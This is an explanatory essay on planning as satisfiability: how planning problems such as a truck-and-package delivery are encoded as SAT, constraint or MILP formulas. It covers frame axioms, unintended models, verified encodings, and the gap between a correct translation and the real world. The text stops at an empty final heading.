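# When a solver's answer becomes a plan: lessons from planning as satisfiability

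## What planners and solvers are, and how they differ

In artificial intelligence, a planning program, or planner, takes a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. A solver is more general. It takes variables and conditions on them, and returns values that meet the conditions, whatever the variables stand for. Planning as satisfiability, a technique Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed in 1992, uses a solver to find plans. A program translates the planning problem into a logical formula, the solver finds values that make the formula true, and the program converts those values into a plan. The solver has no built-in representation of actions or goals, which raises the question of what makes its answer a plan and what else has to hold before the answer can have effects in the world.

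### The classical planning problem

Most of the theory concerns classical planning, a deliberately simple case. The single start state is completely known. Each action has fixed preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and fixed effects, which always follow. Only the planned actions change the state.

In *Planning and SAT*, Rintanen (2021) defines a planning problem as a tuple ⟨X, I, A, G⟩. X is a set of state variables, each true or false; I is the initial state, which gives every variable a value; A is the set of actions; and G is a formula describing the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions from A such that each action's precondition is true when the action is taken and G is true at the end.

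*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives a small example. A robot stands at place a, and three boxes stand at places b, c and d. The goal is to bring the boxes together in any one place. The robot can go from one place to another, or push a box from one place to another if it starts in the same place as the box. Four actions are enough: go from a to c, push the box there to b, go from b to d, and push the box there to b. Someone can check this plan by hand by listing where everything is and updating the list after each action. The order matters because the robot cannot push a box it has not yet reached.

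A planner works only from a *domain description*, a written account of objects, facts, actions, preconditions and effects. Researchers write it in a formal language, such as STRIPS or the later Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). If a door is locked and the description does not mention locks, the planner will return plans that go through the door.

### What solvers take in and give back

A SAT solver (the name is short for "satisfiability") takes in a formula whose variables can only be true or false. It looks for a *satisfying assignment*, a set of values that makes the whole formula true, or else establishes that none exists. Consider a formula with three variables, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

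(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ ¬c

All four parts of the formula, called clauses, must be true. The last clause forces c to be false. With c false, the clause (¬a ∨ c) can be true only if a is false. With a false, (a ∨ b) requires b to be true. The remaining clause, (¬a ∨ ¬b), is true because a is false. So the formula has exactly one satisfying assignment: a false, b true, c false. Adding a fifth clause, ¬b, would make the formula unsatisfiable. Solvers constantly use forced steps like these, and when nothing is forced, they try a value and backtrack if it leads to a contradiction. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a solver may run out of time and return no verdict.

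Constraint solvers do a similar job, but their variables can have a longer list of permitted values, such as the digits 1 to 9 or the hours of a working day. A constraint can be any relation among variables, such as a rule that nine cells must all hold different digits.

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver takes linear equations and inequalities as constraints, some of whose variables must be whole numbers, and looks for the solution that minimises or maximises a linear objective, such as total cost. The formula above becomes a + b = 1, a ≤ c and c = 0, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. If the objective is to minimise 5a + 8b, the solver returns b = 1, with an objective value of 8. Without the condition c = 0, it would return a = 1, with a value of 5. A MILP solver returns the best assignment by the stated measure, whereas a SAT solver stops at any assignment that works. From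 the late 1990s, several groups translated planning problems for both constraint and MILP solvers, as Rintanen records.

### From theorem proving to STRIPS

The idea of giving a planning problem to a general-purpose logical program predates these translations. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) treated planning as a theorem-proving problem. Green used QA3, a theorem prover that derives conclusions from axioms. Green worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, where a group was building a mobile robot.

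Green's method makes the state of the world an explicit term in the logic. One axiom says that an object is at b in the starting state s₁. Another says that, for any state s in which the object is at b, it is at c in the state that results from pushing it from b to c. A third says the same of pushing it from c to d. The prover then receives a conjecture: there exists a state in which the object is at d. QA3 proved such conjectures constructively, which means that the proof had to produce the state whose existence it established. In this case the result was

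push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁))

That expression, read from the inside out, is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. The program needed no separate search procedure for plans, and it also answered factual questions, wrote simple computer programs and solved puzzles.

Green's approach did not scale, and his paper explains much of why. Success depended heavily on how a person wrote the axioms. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, many of the axiom sets that users tried produced no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, the prover solved the three-disc version easily, but four discs could be much harder. Green also described what John McCarthy had named the frame problem. When every fact belongs to a particular state, the prover has to prove unchanged facts again after each action. If the robot crosses the room, for example,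 the prover needs an axiom and a proof step to conclude that the boxes have not moved.

In the three-box example with four places, there are 16 elementary facts about where the robot and the boxes are, and 48 possible moves and pushes. A push changes four of those facts and a move changes two, so listing everything that stays the same, case by case, would take 600 statements. General axioms with variables shorten the list, but the prover must still apply them repeatedly during the search. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note on the same system, considered this burden the more serious of two defects in Green's method. The other was that the method merged two searches, one through possible states of the world and one through possible proofs about a single state, which made both hard to guide.

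STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, separated theorem proving from search. It kept a theorem prover, but only to check whether the goal or an action's preconditions held in a given state. To search from state to state, it used means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with the goal and picks actions that would reduce the difference. Each action had a precondition, a delete list of facts that might stop being true and an add list of facts that would become true. Any fact on neither list stayed the same. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call this convention the "STRIPS assumption" in *STRIPS, a retrospective* and consider it arguably their main technical contribution. They also admit that they arrived at it out of frustration with the logic, and that their treatment of the frame problem was "vague and flawed" until others gave it a precise meaning years later.

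With this convention, STRIPS easily found the four-action plan for the three boxes. Green's prover had solved only a simpler version that needed two actions. The people who built STRIPS made this comparison on a single toy problem, but later research bore it out, as most work on automatic planning for many years started from the STRIPS representation. Planners became specialised programs, with states, actions and goals built into their code and search methods designed around them. The 1992 proposal returned the search to a general-purpose logical program, but one that looks for a satisfying assignment instead of a proof.

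### What makes an answer a plan

A specialised planner returns a list of named actions, which already looks like a plan. A solver returns values, and the small formula solved above shows how little we can tell from them about their use.

Suppose that a and b are the input and output of an inverter, a circuit element whose output is always the opposite of its input. The input can carry a signal only when switch c is on, and the switch is off. The four clauses describe this circuit exactly, and the satisfying assignment is a description of its state, with no signal at the input and a signal at the output. Now suppose that a and b stand for sending out van A and van B from a depot. There is one delivery to make and one driver, so exactly one van must go. Van A can be loaded only if the ramp works (c), and the ramp is broken. The clauses and the assignment are the same as before, but the assignment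 now amounts to an instruction to send van B.

Sudoku can be encoded in the same way. With one true-or-false variable for each digit in each cell, 729 in all, the rules become clauses and a satisfying assignment is a completed grid. A single solver can therefore check a circuit, fill in a puzzle and return a delivery schedule without any change to its code. Green's prover was already general in this way. It returned a place when given the conjecture that the object is somewhere, and a push when given the conjecture that there is a state in which the object is at c.

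The difference might lie in the formula, if planning problems share some structure that other problems lack. It might also lie in the domain description, where certain variables are defined as actions, in how the search selects its answer, or in the people and machines that receive it. Several of these may matter at once, and some discussions go wrong by confusing them. To distinguish them, it helps to ask whether the formula matches the written description, whether the description matches the world, and whether anyone acts on the answer.

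*Translation correctness* means that the satisfying assignments of the formula are exactly the plans that the domain description allows, within the number of steps that the formula covers. An encoding that left out the clause about the ramp would fail, because it would let van A leave. Such errors occur in serious software. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify a translation in both directions. They proved that if a plan within the length limit exists, the formula has a satisfying assignment, and that any assignment that their program decodes yields a valid plan. They then used the verified translation to test Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, and found that it sometimes reported that no plan of a given length existed when one did.

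*World fidelity* is how well the domain description matches the part of the world in which the plan would be carried out. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) gives the example of traffic lights that detect cars by their metal and so have a poor model of bicycles. Another of Smith's examples is the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland, which in October 1960 indicated a large Soviet attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith argued that proving the station's programs correct would not have helped, since such a proof relates a program to a model and does not show whether the model fits the world. Smith was writing about program verification, but the argument applies to planning with little change. The theorem that Abdulaziz and Kurz proved takes the domain description as given, so it would hold even if the description were of a building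 that does not exist.

The SRI group met the same difficulty with its robot, Shakey. When Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had predicted, as Fikes and Nilsson's retrospective recounts. To handle this, the group added a second program that worked out which facts had to hold after each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. The program checked those facts during execution and triggered replanning when necessary.

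An *executor* is the machine, person or institution that carries out a solver's answer. At the depot, it is the driver who takes van B onto the road. Green uses the word when telling the reader to assume that a robot is "the executor of these actions". Fikes and Nilsson warned readers not to confuse an operator, which the planner applies to a description, with the routine that actually moves the robot. In one of their test problems, STRIPS produced a six-action plan for turning on a light switch, in which the robot pushes a box to the wall and climbs onto it. The real robot could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches. There was also a potential executor at Thule, but the officials who assessed the warning judged an attack unlikely, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

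A *consequential plan* is an answer that is selected for its predicted effects and would bring them about if carried out. "Send van B" qualifies if it was chosen because the parcel was predicted to arrive, and if sending the van would in fact get it there. A completed Sudoku does not qualify, because none of the puzzle's rules concerns what would happen if someone wrote the digits down. A plan can be consequential even if no one carries it out. The definition leaves open whether a SAT solver, which only tests values against clauses, can select anything for its effects, or whether that selection happens when someone writes the description and the goal.

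### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal results can establish translation correctness for a given encoding with more certainty than any experiment, but they apply only to the written description of a problem. Planning competitions, in which organisers run many planners on the same problems, measure how quickly programs find plans and how many problems they solve. These problems are also written descriptions, so a high score is not evidence that a plan would work in a real warehouse. Experiments in which machines learn or write the domain description come closer to testing world fidelity, because they can reveal a plan that is valid under the description but wrong for the task.

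Deployed systems provide evidence on all three questions at once. A spacecraft that follows a computed plan, for example, needs a sound translation, an adequate description and an executor. But such cases are few, their operators choose what to publish, and when something fails it can be hard to tell which part was at fault. Studies of people who follow or approve computed plans provide evidence about the executor by measuring how often people depart from a plan and whether they catch its errors. Conceptual argument cannot establish how any system behaves, but it is needed to decide whether a solver that returns plans is in any sense an agent, and how far experience with solvers applies to oracle AI, meaning AI systems that answer questions or propose actions but do not themselves act on the world.

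## How a planning problem is turned into a logical formula

A satisfying assignment gives each variable a single value, but facts can change during a plan, as when a package moves from one place to another. Kautz and Selman's 1992 method therefore gives every fact a separate variable for each point in time. The fact "the package is at B" gets one variable for time 0, another for time 1, and so on. Each action likewise gets a variable for each step at which it could occur. The planner has to fix the number of steps to allow, called the *horizon*, before writing the formula.

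### The clauses for a truck and a package

Suppose that a truck and a package are both at A, and a customer wants the package at B. The domain description uses five facts. The truck can be at A (TruckA) or at B (TruckB), and the package can be at A (PackA), at B (PackB) or in the truck (PackIn). There are three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | TruckA, PackA | PackIn | PackA |
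| Drive | TruckA | TruckB | TruckA |
| Unload | TruckB, PackIn | PackB | PackIn |

To keep the example small, the truck cannot drive back, and nobody can load at B or unload at A. A subscript gives the time, so PackB₃ means the package is at B at time 3, and Load₀ means someone loads it between times 0 and 1. The formula x → y means "if x, then y" and is the same clause as ¬x ∨ y.

Five clauses describe the start: TruckA₀, ¬TruckB₀, PackA₀, ¬PackB₀ and ¬PackIn₀. One clause gives the goal, which for a horizon of 3 is PackB₃. The negative start clauses are easy to overlook, because a STRIPS description lists only the facts that are true at the start. *Encoding Plans in Propositional Logic* (Kautz, McAllester and Selman, 1996) therefore adds a negative clause for each unlisted fact. Without ¬PackB₀, a solver could satisfy the formula for horizon 0 by setting PackB₀ to true, which would put the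 package at B before any action.

Eleven clauses per step connect the actions with their preconditions and effects. The four for loading at time 0 are Load₀ → TruckA₀, Load₀ → PackA₀, Load₀ → PackIn₁ and Load₀ → ¬PackA₁. Three more clauses per step, such as ¬Load₀ ∨ ¬Drive₀, prevent two actions from happening at once.

All of this covers what changes when someone acts. What stays the same needs clauses too, which is the frame problem that burdened Green's prover. A *frame axiom* is a clause under which a fact keeps its value unless some action changes it. For the package arriving at B, it is

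(¬PackBₜ ∧ PackBₜ₊₁) → Unloadₜ

If the package was not at B and now is, someone must have unloaded it. Each of the five facts needs one such clause for becoming true and one for becoming false. If no action can cause a change, the clause forbids it. For instance, no action in this description removes the package from B, so the clause is PackBₜ → PackBₜ₊₁.

Each step contributes 24 clauses, and the start and goal add six. At horizon 3, the formula has 29 variables and 78 clauses.

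Frame axioms of this kind are called explanatory because they list the actions that could explain a change. An older kind, called "classical", has a separate statement for each pair of an action and a fact it doesn't change. The STRIPS example with three boxes took 600 classical statements. The same example has 32 explanatory axioms per step, and none of them lists more than 12 actions.

### Trying one horizon after another

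The planner starts with a short horizon and lengthens it until the solver finds a satisfying assignment. At horizon 0, the goal clause PackB₀ contradicts the start clause ¬PackB₀.

At horizon 1, PackB₁ must be true. The package was not at B at time 0, so by the frame axiom Unload₀ must also be true. Unloading requires the truck to be at B at time 0, which contradicts a start clause, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

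At horizon 2, PackB₂ must be true. PackB₁ is false, by the argument for horizon 1, so Unload₁ must be true, which requires both TruckB₁ and PackIn₁. Under the frame axioms, the truck can reach B by then only through Drive₀, and the package can get into the truck only through Load₀. An exclusion clause prevents Drive₀ and Load₀ from both being true, so this formula is also unsatisfiable.

At horizon 3, the same reasoning forces Unload₂, which requires the truck to be at B with the package inside at time 2. Driving and loading must therefore both have happened at time 0 or time 1. They cannot share a step. Driving before loading fails, because loading requires the truck to be at A. That leaves Load₀, Drive₁ and Unload₂, and these three settle every other value. The formula has exactly one satisfying assignment, in which 11 of the 29 variables are true:

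| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | TruckA | TruckA | TruckB | TruckB |
| Package | PackA | PackIn | PackIn | PackB |
| Next action | Load | Drive | Unload | |

A small program, the decoder, picks out the true action variables in order of time and prints the plan: load, drive, unload.

Testing every horizon in turn finds a plan with the fewest steps, but it can be slow. Rintanen shows that the slowest tests are often those just below the first horizon that works, where the solver has to rule out every possibility. Planners can avoid some of these tests by testing several horizons in parallel, or by doubling the horizon and then narrowing it down. In *Pushing the Envelope* (1996), Kautz and Selman give the example of a shortest plan with seven steps, for which the search would try horizons 2, 4, 8, 6 and 7. Doubling works only if the formula also allows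 plans shorter than the horizon. The truck formula allows them, and at horizon 4 it has four satisfying assignments, which differ only in the step at which nothing happens.

An unsatisfiable formula at horizon 2 shows only that no plan fits into two steps. If no plan existed at all, for example because the package was bolted to the floor at A, the planner could keep raising the horizon forever unless it had an upper limit. The number of possible states always provides one. The truck problem has five true-or-false facts, which allow 32 states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it can have at most 31 actions. But with 100 facts, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10³⁰ actions.

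### Assignments that are not plans

Removing only the frame axiom for the package arriving at B makes horizon 1 satisfiable. The solver can set PackB₁ to true and all three actions to false, and keep every other fact as it was at the start. This assignment satisfies all the remaining clauses. The decoder finds no actions and returns an empty plan, although the customer has received nothing. The assignment also places the package at both A and B at time 1, since no clause prevents that.

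Kautz, McAllester and Selman call solutions of this sort "unintended models" (logicians use *model* for a satisfying assignment). They are harmless in deductive planning but a problem for a SAT solver. A theorem prover such as Green's looks for a proof that the goal holds in every assignment that satisfies the axioms. Without the frame axiom, the package jumps to B in some assignments but stays at A in others, so the prover cannot prove that doing nothing will deliver it. It can still prove that loading, driving and unloading will deliver it, because that proof doesn't use the missing axiom. A SAT solver needs only one satisfying assignment, so it can return one in which the package jumps. A missing axiom may therefore cause a prover to miss valid plans, but it may cause a solver to return invalid ones. This is why, according to Kautz and Selman, the axioms for the satisfiability approach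 generally have to be stronger than those for deduction.

The 1992 proposal already dealt with the problem. Racey's *Planning as Satisfiability*, a set of slides on that paper, lists two kinds of "anomalous models". In one, the world changes without any action, as when the package jumps to B. In the other, an action occurs although its preconditions are false.

It is less obvious how an action could occur when its preconditions are false. Green's axioms for pushing covered only an object that was already in the right place and left the result open otherwise. If the truck's clauses had the same gap, the formula for horizon 1 would have another false solution, even with every frame axiom in place. In that solution, Unload₀ would be true while the truck was empty at A, and it would count as the action that the frame axiom requires to explain PackB₁. The clauses Unload₀ → TruckB₀ and Unload₀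 → PackIn₀ rule this out.

Kautz and Selman restate the 1992 conditions that together ensure that every satisfying assignment is a valid plan. Each action implies its preconditions and effects, exactly one action occurs at each step, the start state is complete, and every action has classical frame axioms. These axioms have the form "if someone drives, a package that is not at B stays away from B", so they have no effect at a step where no action occurs. Ernst, Millstein and Weld point out in *Automatic SAT-Compilation of Planning Problems* (1997) that facts at the next time "can therefore take on arbitrary values", which means the package could again arrive by itself. To prevent this, they add a clause requiring at least one action at each step, and a dummy action for doing nothing.

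### Different encodings of one problem

The truck formula is a *linear* encoding, which allows only one action per step. Linear encodings grow quickly. If an action moves one of 20 blocks from a second block to a third, there are up to 20³, or 8,000, action variables at each step. Kautz and Selman reduced the number by using separate variables for the block that moves, the block it leaves and the block it lands on, for a total of 60 per step. Using this method, they solved problems with 20 blocks and 20 moves.

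Formulas also shrink if several actions can share a step, because the horizon gets shorter. Blum and Furst's 1995 planner, Graphplan, works on a graph with alternating layers of facts and actions. Kautz and Selman converted such graphs into clauses. In a *Graphplan-based* encoding, each fact implies that some action produced it in the previous step or that a dummy "maintain" action preserved it. Actions imply their preconditions but not their effects, so an assignment can contain actions that achieve nothing, which the decoder deletes. Only conflicting actions exclude each other, so ten trucks at ten depots could all load in one step.

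Encodings exclude pairs of actions from the same step if one destroys a precondition of the other, even when their effects do not contradict each other. Suppose that one of two vans must always stay at the depot, so each van may leave only if the other is there. Both preconditions can hold at the start of a step, and the effects of leaving do not contradict each other, but once either van has gone, the other may not leave. For simple STRIPS actions, excluding such pairs means that the actions within a step can be carried out in any order and always lead to the same state. A plan with this property is called a ∀-step plan (∀ is the logical symbol for "for all").

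An ∃-step plan ("there exists") requires only that the actions in each step work in at least one order. Rintanen, Heljanko and Niemelä, in *Planning as satisfiability* (2006), illustrate the difference with four Russian dolls, nested by putting the smallest into the next, that one into the third, and so on. This takes three steps in a ∀-step plan but one in an ∃-step plan. In the truck example, the ∀-step rule forbids loading and driving in the same step because nobody can load a truck that has left. An ∃-step encoding that lists loading before driving allows both in the first step, with unloading in the second, so it succeeds at horizon 2. Whether the formula for horizon 2 is satisfiable therefore depends on the encoding as well as on the problem. Rintanen and colleagues stress that this parallelism does not represent simultaneous events. The decoded plan is still to load, drive and unload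 the truck, in that order.

*State-based* encodings look least like plans. Most of their clauses describe what makes a single state possible, for instance that a package can be in only one place. If we add that rule to the truck formula that lacks the frame axiom, there is again no solution at horizon 1. PackB₁ now requires PackA₁ to be false, and only Load₀ can make it false, but Load₀ puts the package in the truck, so it cannot also be at B. For a logistics problem with trucks and aeroplanes, Kautz and Selman also removed the action variables. One of their rules says that an object at a place either stays there or goes into a vehicle parked there. The solver returns a sequence of states, and another program works out which actions connect them. Finding those actions can itself be a hard search problem, although it was easy in the domains they examined.

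*Causal* encodings do without frame axioms in another way. Every precondition must have a source, either an earlier action or the start state, and no action that would undo the precondition may come between its source and its use. In the truck example, unloading needs TruckB, whose source is driving, and PackIn, whose source is loading. Kautz and colleagues found that a refined version of this encoding grows more slowly than all the others as problems get larger.

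The most compact formulas of 1996 were written by hand, and some included facts about the domain that STRIPS cannot express. Ernst and colleagues built a compiler that produces formulas from STRIPS descriptions, and used it to compare eight main encodings. Explanatory frame axioms gave the smallest formulas and the fastest solutions when each action had either its own variable or one variable for each of its arguments.

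### What the solver receives

Kautz and Selman report that the solvers in the 1996 experiments had "no explicit indication as to what stood for a goal" or for an action. A SAT solver's input is a file of numbers. Abdulaziz and Kurz print part of one for a robot that has to move from one room to another, including the line "5 -6 1 0", where the 0 only marks the end of the clause. The line is a frame axiom, meaning that the robot was in the second room at time 0, or it is not there at time 1, or it moved. The encoder and decoder use a table in which 1 stands for the move, but that table is not part of the solver's input.

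Start and goal clauses also look alike, since each fixes the value of one variable. Kautz and Selman considered this a strength. Most planners at the time searched strictly forwards from the start or backwards from the goal, whereas a solver can draw conclusions from any clause at any point.

Suppose a clerk finds the package at B at time 3 and wants to know how it got there. PackB₃ is now an observation instead of a goal, but the formula has the same clauses and the solver returns the same assignment. The clerk reads "load, drive, unload" as an account of the past, while a dispatcher reads it as a proposal. Whether the answer is a plan therefore depends on what the person who put PackB₃ into the formula wants to do with the answer. It doesn't depend on the formula having action variables, since the state-based logistics formula had none and its answers still yielded plans.

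### What the theorems guarantee

Kautz and colleagues define a correct encoding as one that takes a planning problem and a number n and produces a formula that is satisfiable if and only if the problem has a plan of at most n actions. They call an encoding *constructive* if a fast procedure can also turn every satisfying assignment into a plan that solves the problem.

For linear encodings, the proof is by induction on time. The start clauses allow only one state at time 0. If the values at time t describe a state reachable from the start, the action clauses and frame axioms allow only states at time t + 1 that one more action can produce. The values at the horizon therefore describe a reachable state, and the goal clause ensures that the goal is true in it. Conversely, the states that a valid plan passes through form a satisfying assignment.

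The guarantee is weaker for encodings that allow several actions per step. Rintanen proves that if the ∀-step or ∃-step formula for a given horizon is satisfiable, then a plan with that many steps exists, but the converse can fail. In the truck example, if an ∃-step encoding lists driving before loading, its formula for horizon 2 is unsatisfiable, even though the definition allows a two-step plan. The search can still find the plan at a longer horizon, because a plan with n actions always satisfies the formula for horizon n, with one action in each step.

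### Why finding a plan is harder than checking one

Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and few researchers expect the two classes to be equal, so it may seem odd that a SAT solver can find plans.

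Kautz and Selman attribute the difference to how long plans can be. The Tower of Hanoi has a short description, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and more than a million for 20. A formula with separate variables for every step would therefore need more than a million variables for each fact in the 20-disc puzzle. If we ask only for plans whose length is polynomial in the size of the description, the formula's size is polynomial too, and a computer can check the plan quickly. This bounded problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP but no harder. According to Rintanen, most classes of planning problems have plans of polynomial length.

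Checking a plan is easy because it involves no choices. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action in turn, updates the facts after each one, and tests the goal at the end. VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, is a well-known validator. For the four-action plan that brings three boxes together, a validator makes four updates. A program that has to find the plan has 48 possible actions to choose from at each step, which gives more than five million sequences of four. Preconditions immediately rule out most of these sequences, and good solvers skip many more, but the worst case is still exponential.

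Checking a plan can become hard if the plan leaves the order of its actions open. Rintanen and colleagues proved that when preconditions can be arbitrary logical formulas, deciding whether the actions in a step work in every order is as hard as deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. Practical encodings avoid this by testing pairs of actions for conflicts, which is quick but rules out some combinations that would work.

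Anyone can check a plan by running a validator on it, but when a planner reports that no plan of any length exists, there may be no short certificate to check. Abdulaziz and Kurz note that short certificates for such answers cannot exist in general unless NP and PSPACE are equal. They see this as a reason to verify the planning program itself.

### A planner with a machine-checked proof

Abdulaziz and Kurz verified a ∀-step encoding in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The program has about 1,200 lines and the proof about 17,500. The translation runs in four stages, from the file format of the planner Fast Downward to the numbered clauses of a SAT file. Each stage has its own theorem, and together the theorems establish the guarantee in both directions, for every valid problem and every horizon.

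The SAT solver in this system is unverified, but users don't have to trust it. When the solver returns an assignment, the decoder produces a plan only if the assignment satisfies the formula. When the solver reports that no satisfying assignment exists, it has to supply a proof, which a separately verified program checks. Users do have to trust the code that reads and writes the files and, if they start from a PDDL description, the program that converts it to Fast Downward's format. "Valid" problems exclude actions with conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the action is performed.

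To test Madagascar, the two researchers generated formulas for problems from past planning competitions, at horizons from 2 to 100 steps and at upper bounds that another algorithm calculated. They ran Madagascar with one of its preprocessing stages turned off, and it gave false negative answers on at least 24 problems. The cause was a set of incorrect exclusion clauses, which prevented compatible actions from sharing a step.

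This error is the reverse of the missing frame axiom. Leaving out a clause can produce a false plan, such as the empty plan for the truck, which a validator would reject as soon as it tested the goal. An incorrect extra clause rules out real plans, so a validator has nothing to check. Abdulaziz and Kurz could find the fault because they had a second encoder whose negative answers they could rely on, although it took about ten times as long to write its formulas and often ran out of memory.

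### A closed road

Suppose the only bridge between A and B closes for repairs, but the domain description does not mention bridges. At horizon 3, the solver still returns the same assignment, which satisfies all 78 clauses, and a validator accepts the plan. The driver loads the package, sets off and has to stop at a barrier. The truck is now at neither A nor B, which the clauses rule out.

An encoding can easily represent a closed road once someone has described it. If RoadOpen were a sixth fact and a precondition for driving, and it started false with no action to change it, the formula would be unsatisfiable at every horizon. Kautz and Selman's state-based logistics formula would need new clauses to represent a closed road, because it had none about how vehicles move and required only that each vehicle be in one place at a time.

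In either case, someone has to know about the repairs and add them to the description. Until then, the solver receives the same file whether the bridge is open or closed. A theorem about the file is true either way, but the truck arrives only if the bridge is open.

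## Adding numbers, time and uncertainty to the encoding

A single true-or-false variable can record whether a bridge is open, but not how much fuel is in a tank. An encoding made of clauses can give each fuel level its own variable, so a tank that holds 0 to 10 units needs 11 variables at each time, plus clauses that specify which level follows which after a drive. Measuring in tenths of a unit raises the number of variables to 101. Binary digits would need far fewer, but Wolfman and Weld (1999), in *The LPSAT Engine & its Application to Resource Planning*, note that formulas of this kind appear very hard to solve. From the late 1990s, researchers therefore translated planning problems for solvers that accept numbers, and for others that accept unknown or random facts.

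### Variables with more than two values

In *CPlan* (1999), van Beek and Chen use a constraint solver and represent each package's position with a single variable, whose values are the places and vehicles where the package could be. In the truck problem, this variable replaces PackA, PackB and PackIn, so no clause is needed to keep the package from being in two places. CPlan also has no action variables, so at horizon 3 it would need 8 variables instead of the 29 used by the clauses. Its constraints are small functions that accept or reject combinations of values, which makes limits on fuel or cargo easy to state.

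The drawback is that someone has to build a new model by hand for every domain. Van Beek and Chen's logistics model included facts that narrow the search, such as that a package needs at least nine steps to get from an ordinary address in one city to an ordinary address in another. They gave several planners an hour each on 30 logistics problems from the 1998 planning competition. CPlan solved 23, and Blackbox, a SAT-based planner by Kautz and Selman, solved four. Much of this gap may come from the hand-written facts, since TLPlan, which searches differently but has its own hand-written knowledge of logistics, also solved 23.

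Do and Kambhampati, in *Solving planning-graph by compiling it into CSP*, automated the modelling. Their program, GP-CSP, reads a PDDL description and builds Graphplan's layered graph. Each fact in a layer becomes a variable whose value is the action that produces the fact, or null if the plan doesn't need the fact. On one logistics problem, GP-CSP used 5 megabytes of memory where Blackbox used more than 70. On a harder one, GP-CSP took 48 minutes and Blackbox less than a minute. More compact constraints and a solver that recorded the reasons for dead ends cut GP-CSP's time to 35 seconds. But GP-CSP started from STRIPS-style descriptions, which have no numbers, so it could not represent fuel limits as CPlan did. Babaki, Pesant and Quimper, in *Solving Classical AI Planning Problems Using Planning-Independent CP Modeling and Search*, judge that solving classical planning problems with constraint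 solvers, one plan length at a time, "has had limited success".

### Fuel as a linear equation

Suppose the truck has a tank of 10 units, full at the start, and the drive from A to B burns 6. A new action, Return, takes the truck back to A and burns another 6. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, three lines describe the fuel F:

F₀ = 10

Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ − 6·Driveₜ − 6·Returnₜ

0 ≤ Fₜ ≤ 10

The second line also serves as a frame axiom, because it keeps the fuel level the same at any step without a trip. The clauses become inequalities such as Loadₜ ≤ TruckAₜ. For the plan load, drive, unload, the fuel levels are 10, 10, 4 and 4.

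Suppose the dispatcher also wants the truck back at A by the end. Any plan must then include at least one drive and one return. Adding up the fuel equations for all the steps gives a final level of at most 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, which is below the lower limit. Waiting and loading add no fuel, so the problem is infeasible at every horizon. Without the fuel equation, the solver would have produced the plan load, drive, unload, return.

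A pump at B would make the round trip possible, but refuelling is awkward to write down. It sets the level to 10 whatever the level was before, and the obvious equation for this multiplies two variables together, which a linear solver can't accept. Kautz and Walser (2000), in *Integer optimization models of AI planning problems*, get around this with an extra variable for the amount added, here called K:

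Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ + Kₜ − 6·Driveₜ − 6·Returnₜ

Kₜ ≤ 10·Refuelₜ

Fₜ₊₁ ≥ 10·Refuelₜ

The second line keeps K at zero unless someone refuels, and the third requires the tank to be full afterwards. A further constraint prevents refuelling and driving in the same step. The truck reaches B with 4 units, so K must be 6, and the truck gets home with 4.

### Half a truck

A MILP solver usually begins by ignoring the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. The resulting problem, called the *linear relaxation*, is much easier to solve, and its best value is a bound that no plan can beat. The solver then picks one of these variables that has a fractional value, fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and solves the relaxation again in each case. It can discard a branch of this search if the branch's bound is worse than the best plan found so far.

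The bound can be very weak for planning problems. Suppose the aim is to deliver the package with as little fuel as possible, and every real plan burns at least 6 units. In the relaxation at horizon 3, the solver can set both Load₀ and Drive₀ to ½, which leaves half of the truck at B with half of the package. It can then set Unload to ½ in each of the next two steps, and the two halves add up to a delivered package. This burns 3 units. At horizon 7, a sixth of a truck can unload six times, and the bound falls to 1.

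Kautz and Walser ran into this in tests with an aeroplane that carries passengers between cities and has to use as little fuel as possible. They solved the problems with CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver:

| Airports | Solving time | Least fuel in any plan | Bound from the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 second | 805 | 388 |
| 4 | 11 seconds | 897 | 109 |
| 5 | 206 seconds | 2,096.5 | 33 |

Each added airport made the problem take at least ten times as long to solve. The bound fell as the true minimum rose, so the solver could use it to rule out fewer and fewer possibilities.

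In 1999, Vossen, Ball, Lotem and Nau found that translating SAT clauses directly into inequalities performed poorly, while their "state-change" formulation was competitive. Its variables represent changes to facts instead of the facts themselves, which Kautz and Walser explain usually gives a stronger relaxation. In 2005, van den Briel and Kambhampati described Optiplan, an integer-programming planner that combined the state-change idea with Graphplan's graph.

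### What an objective function adds

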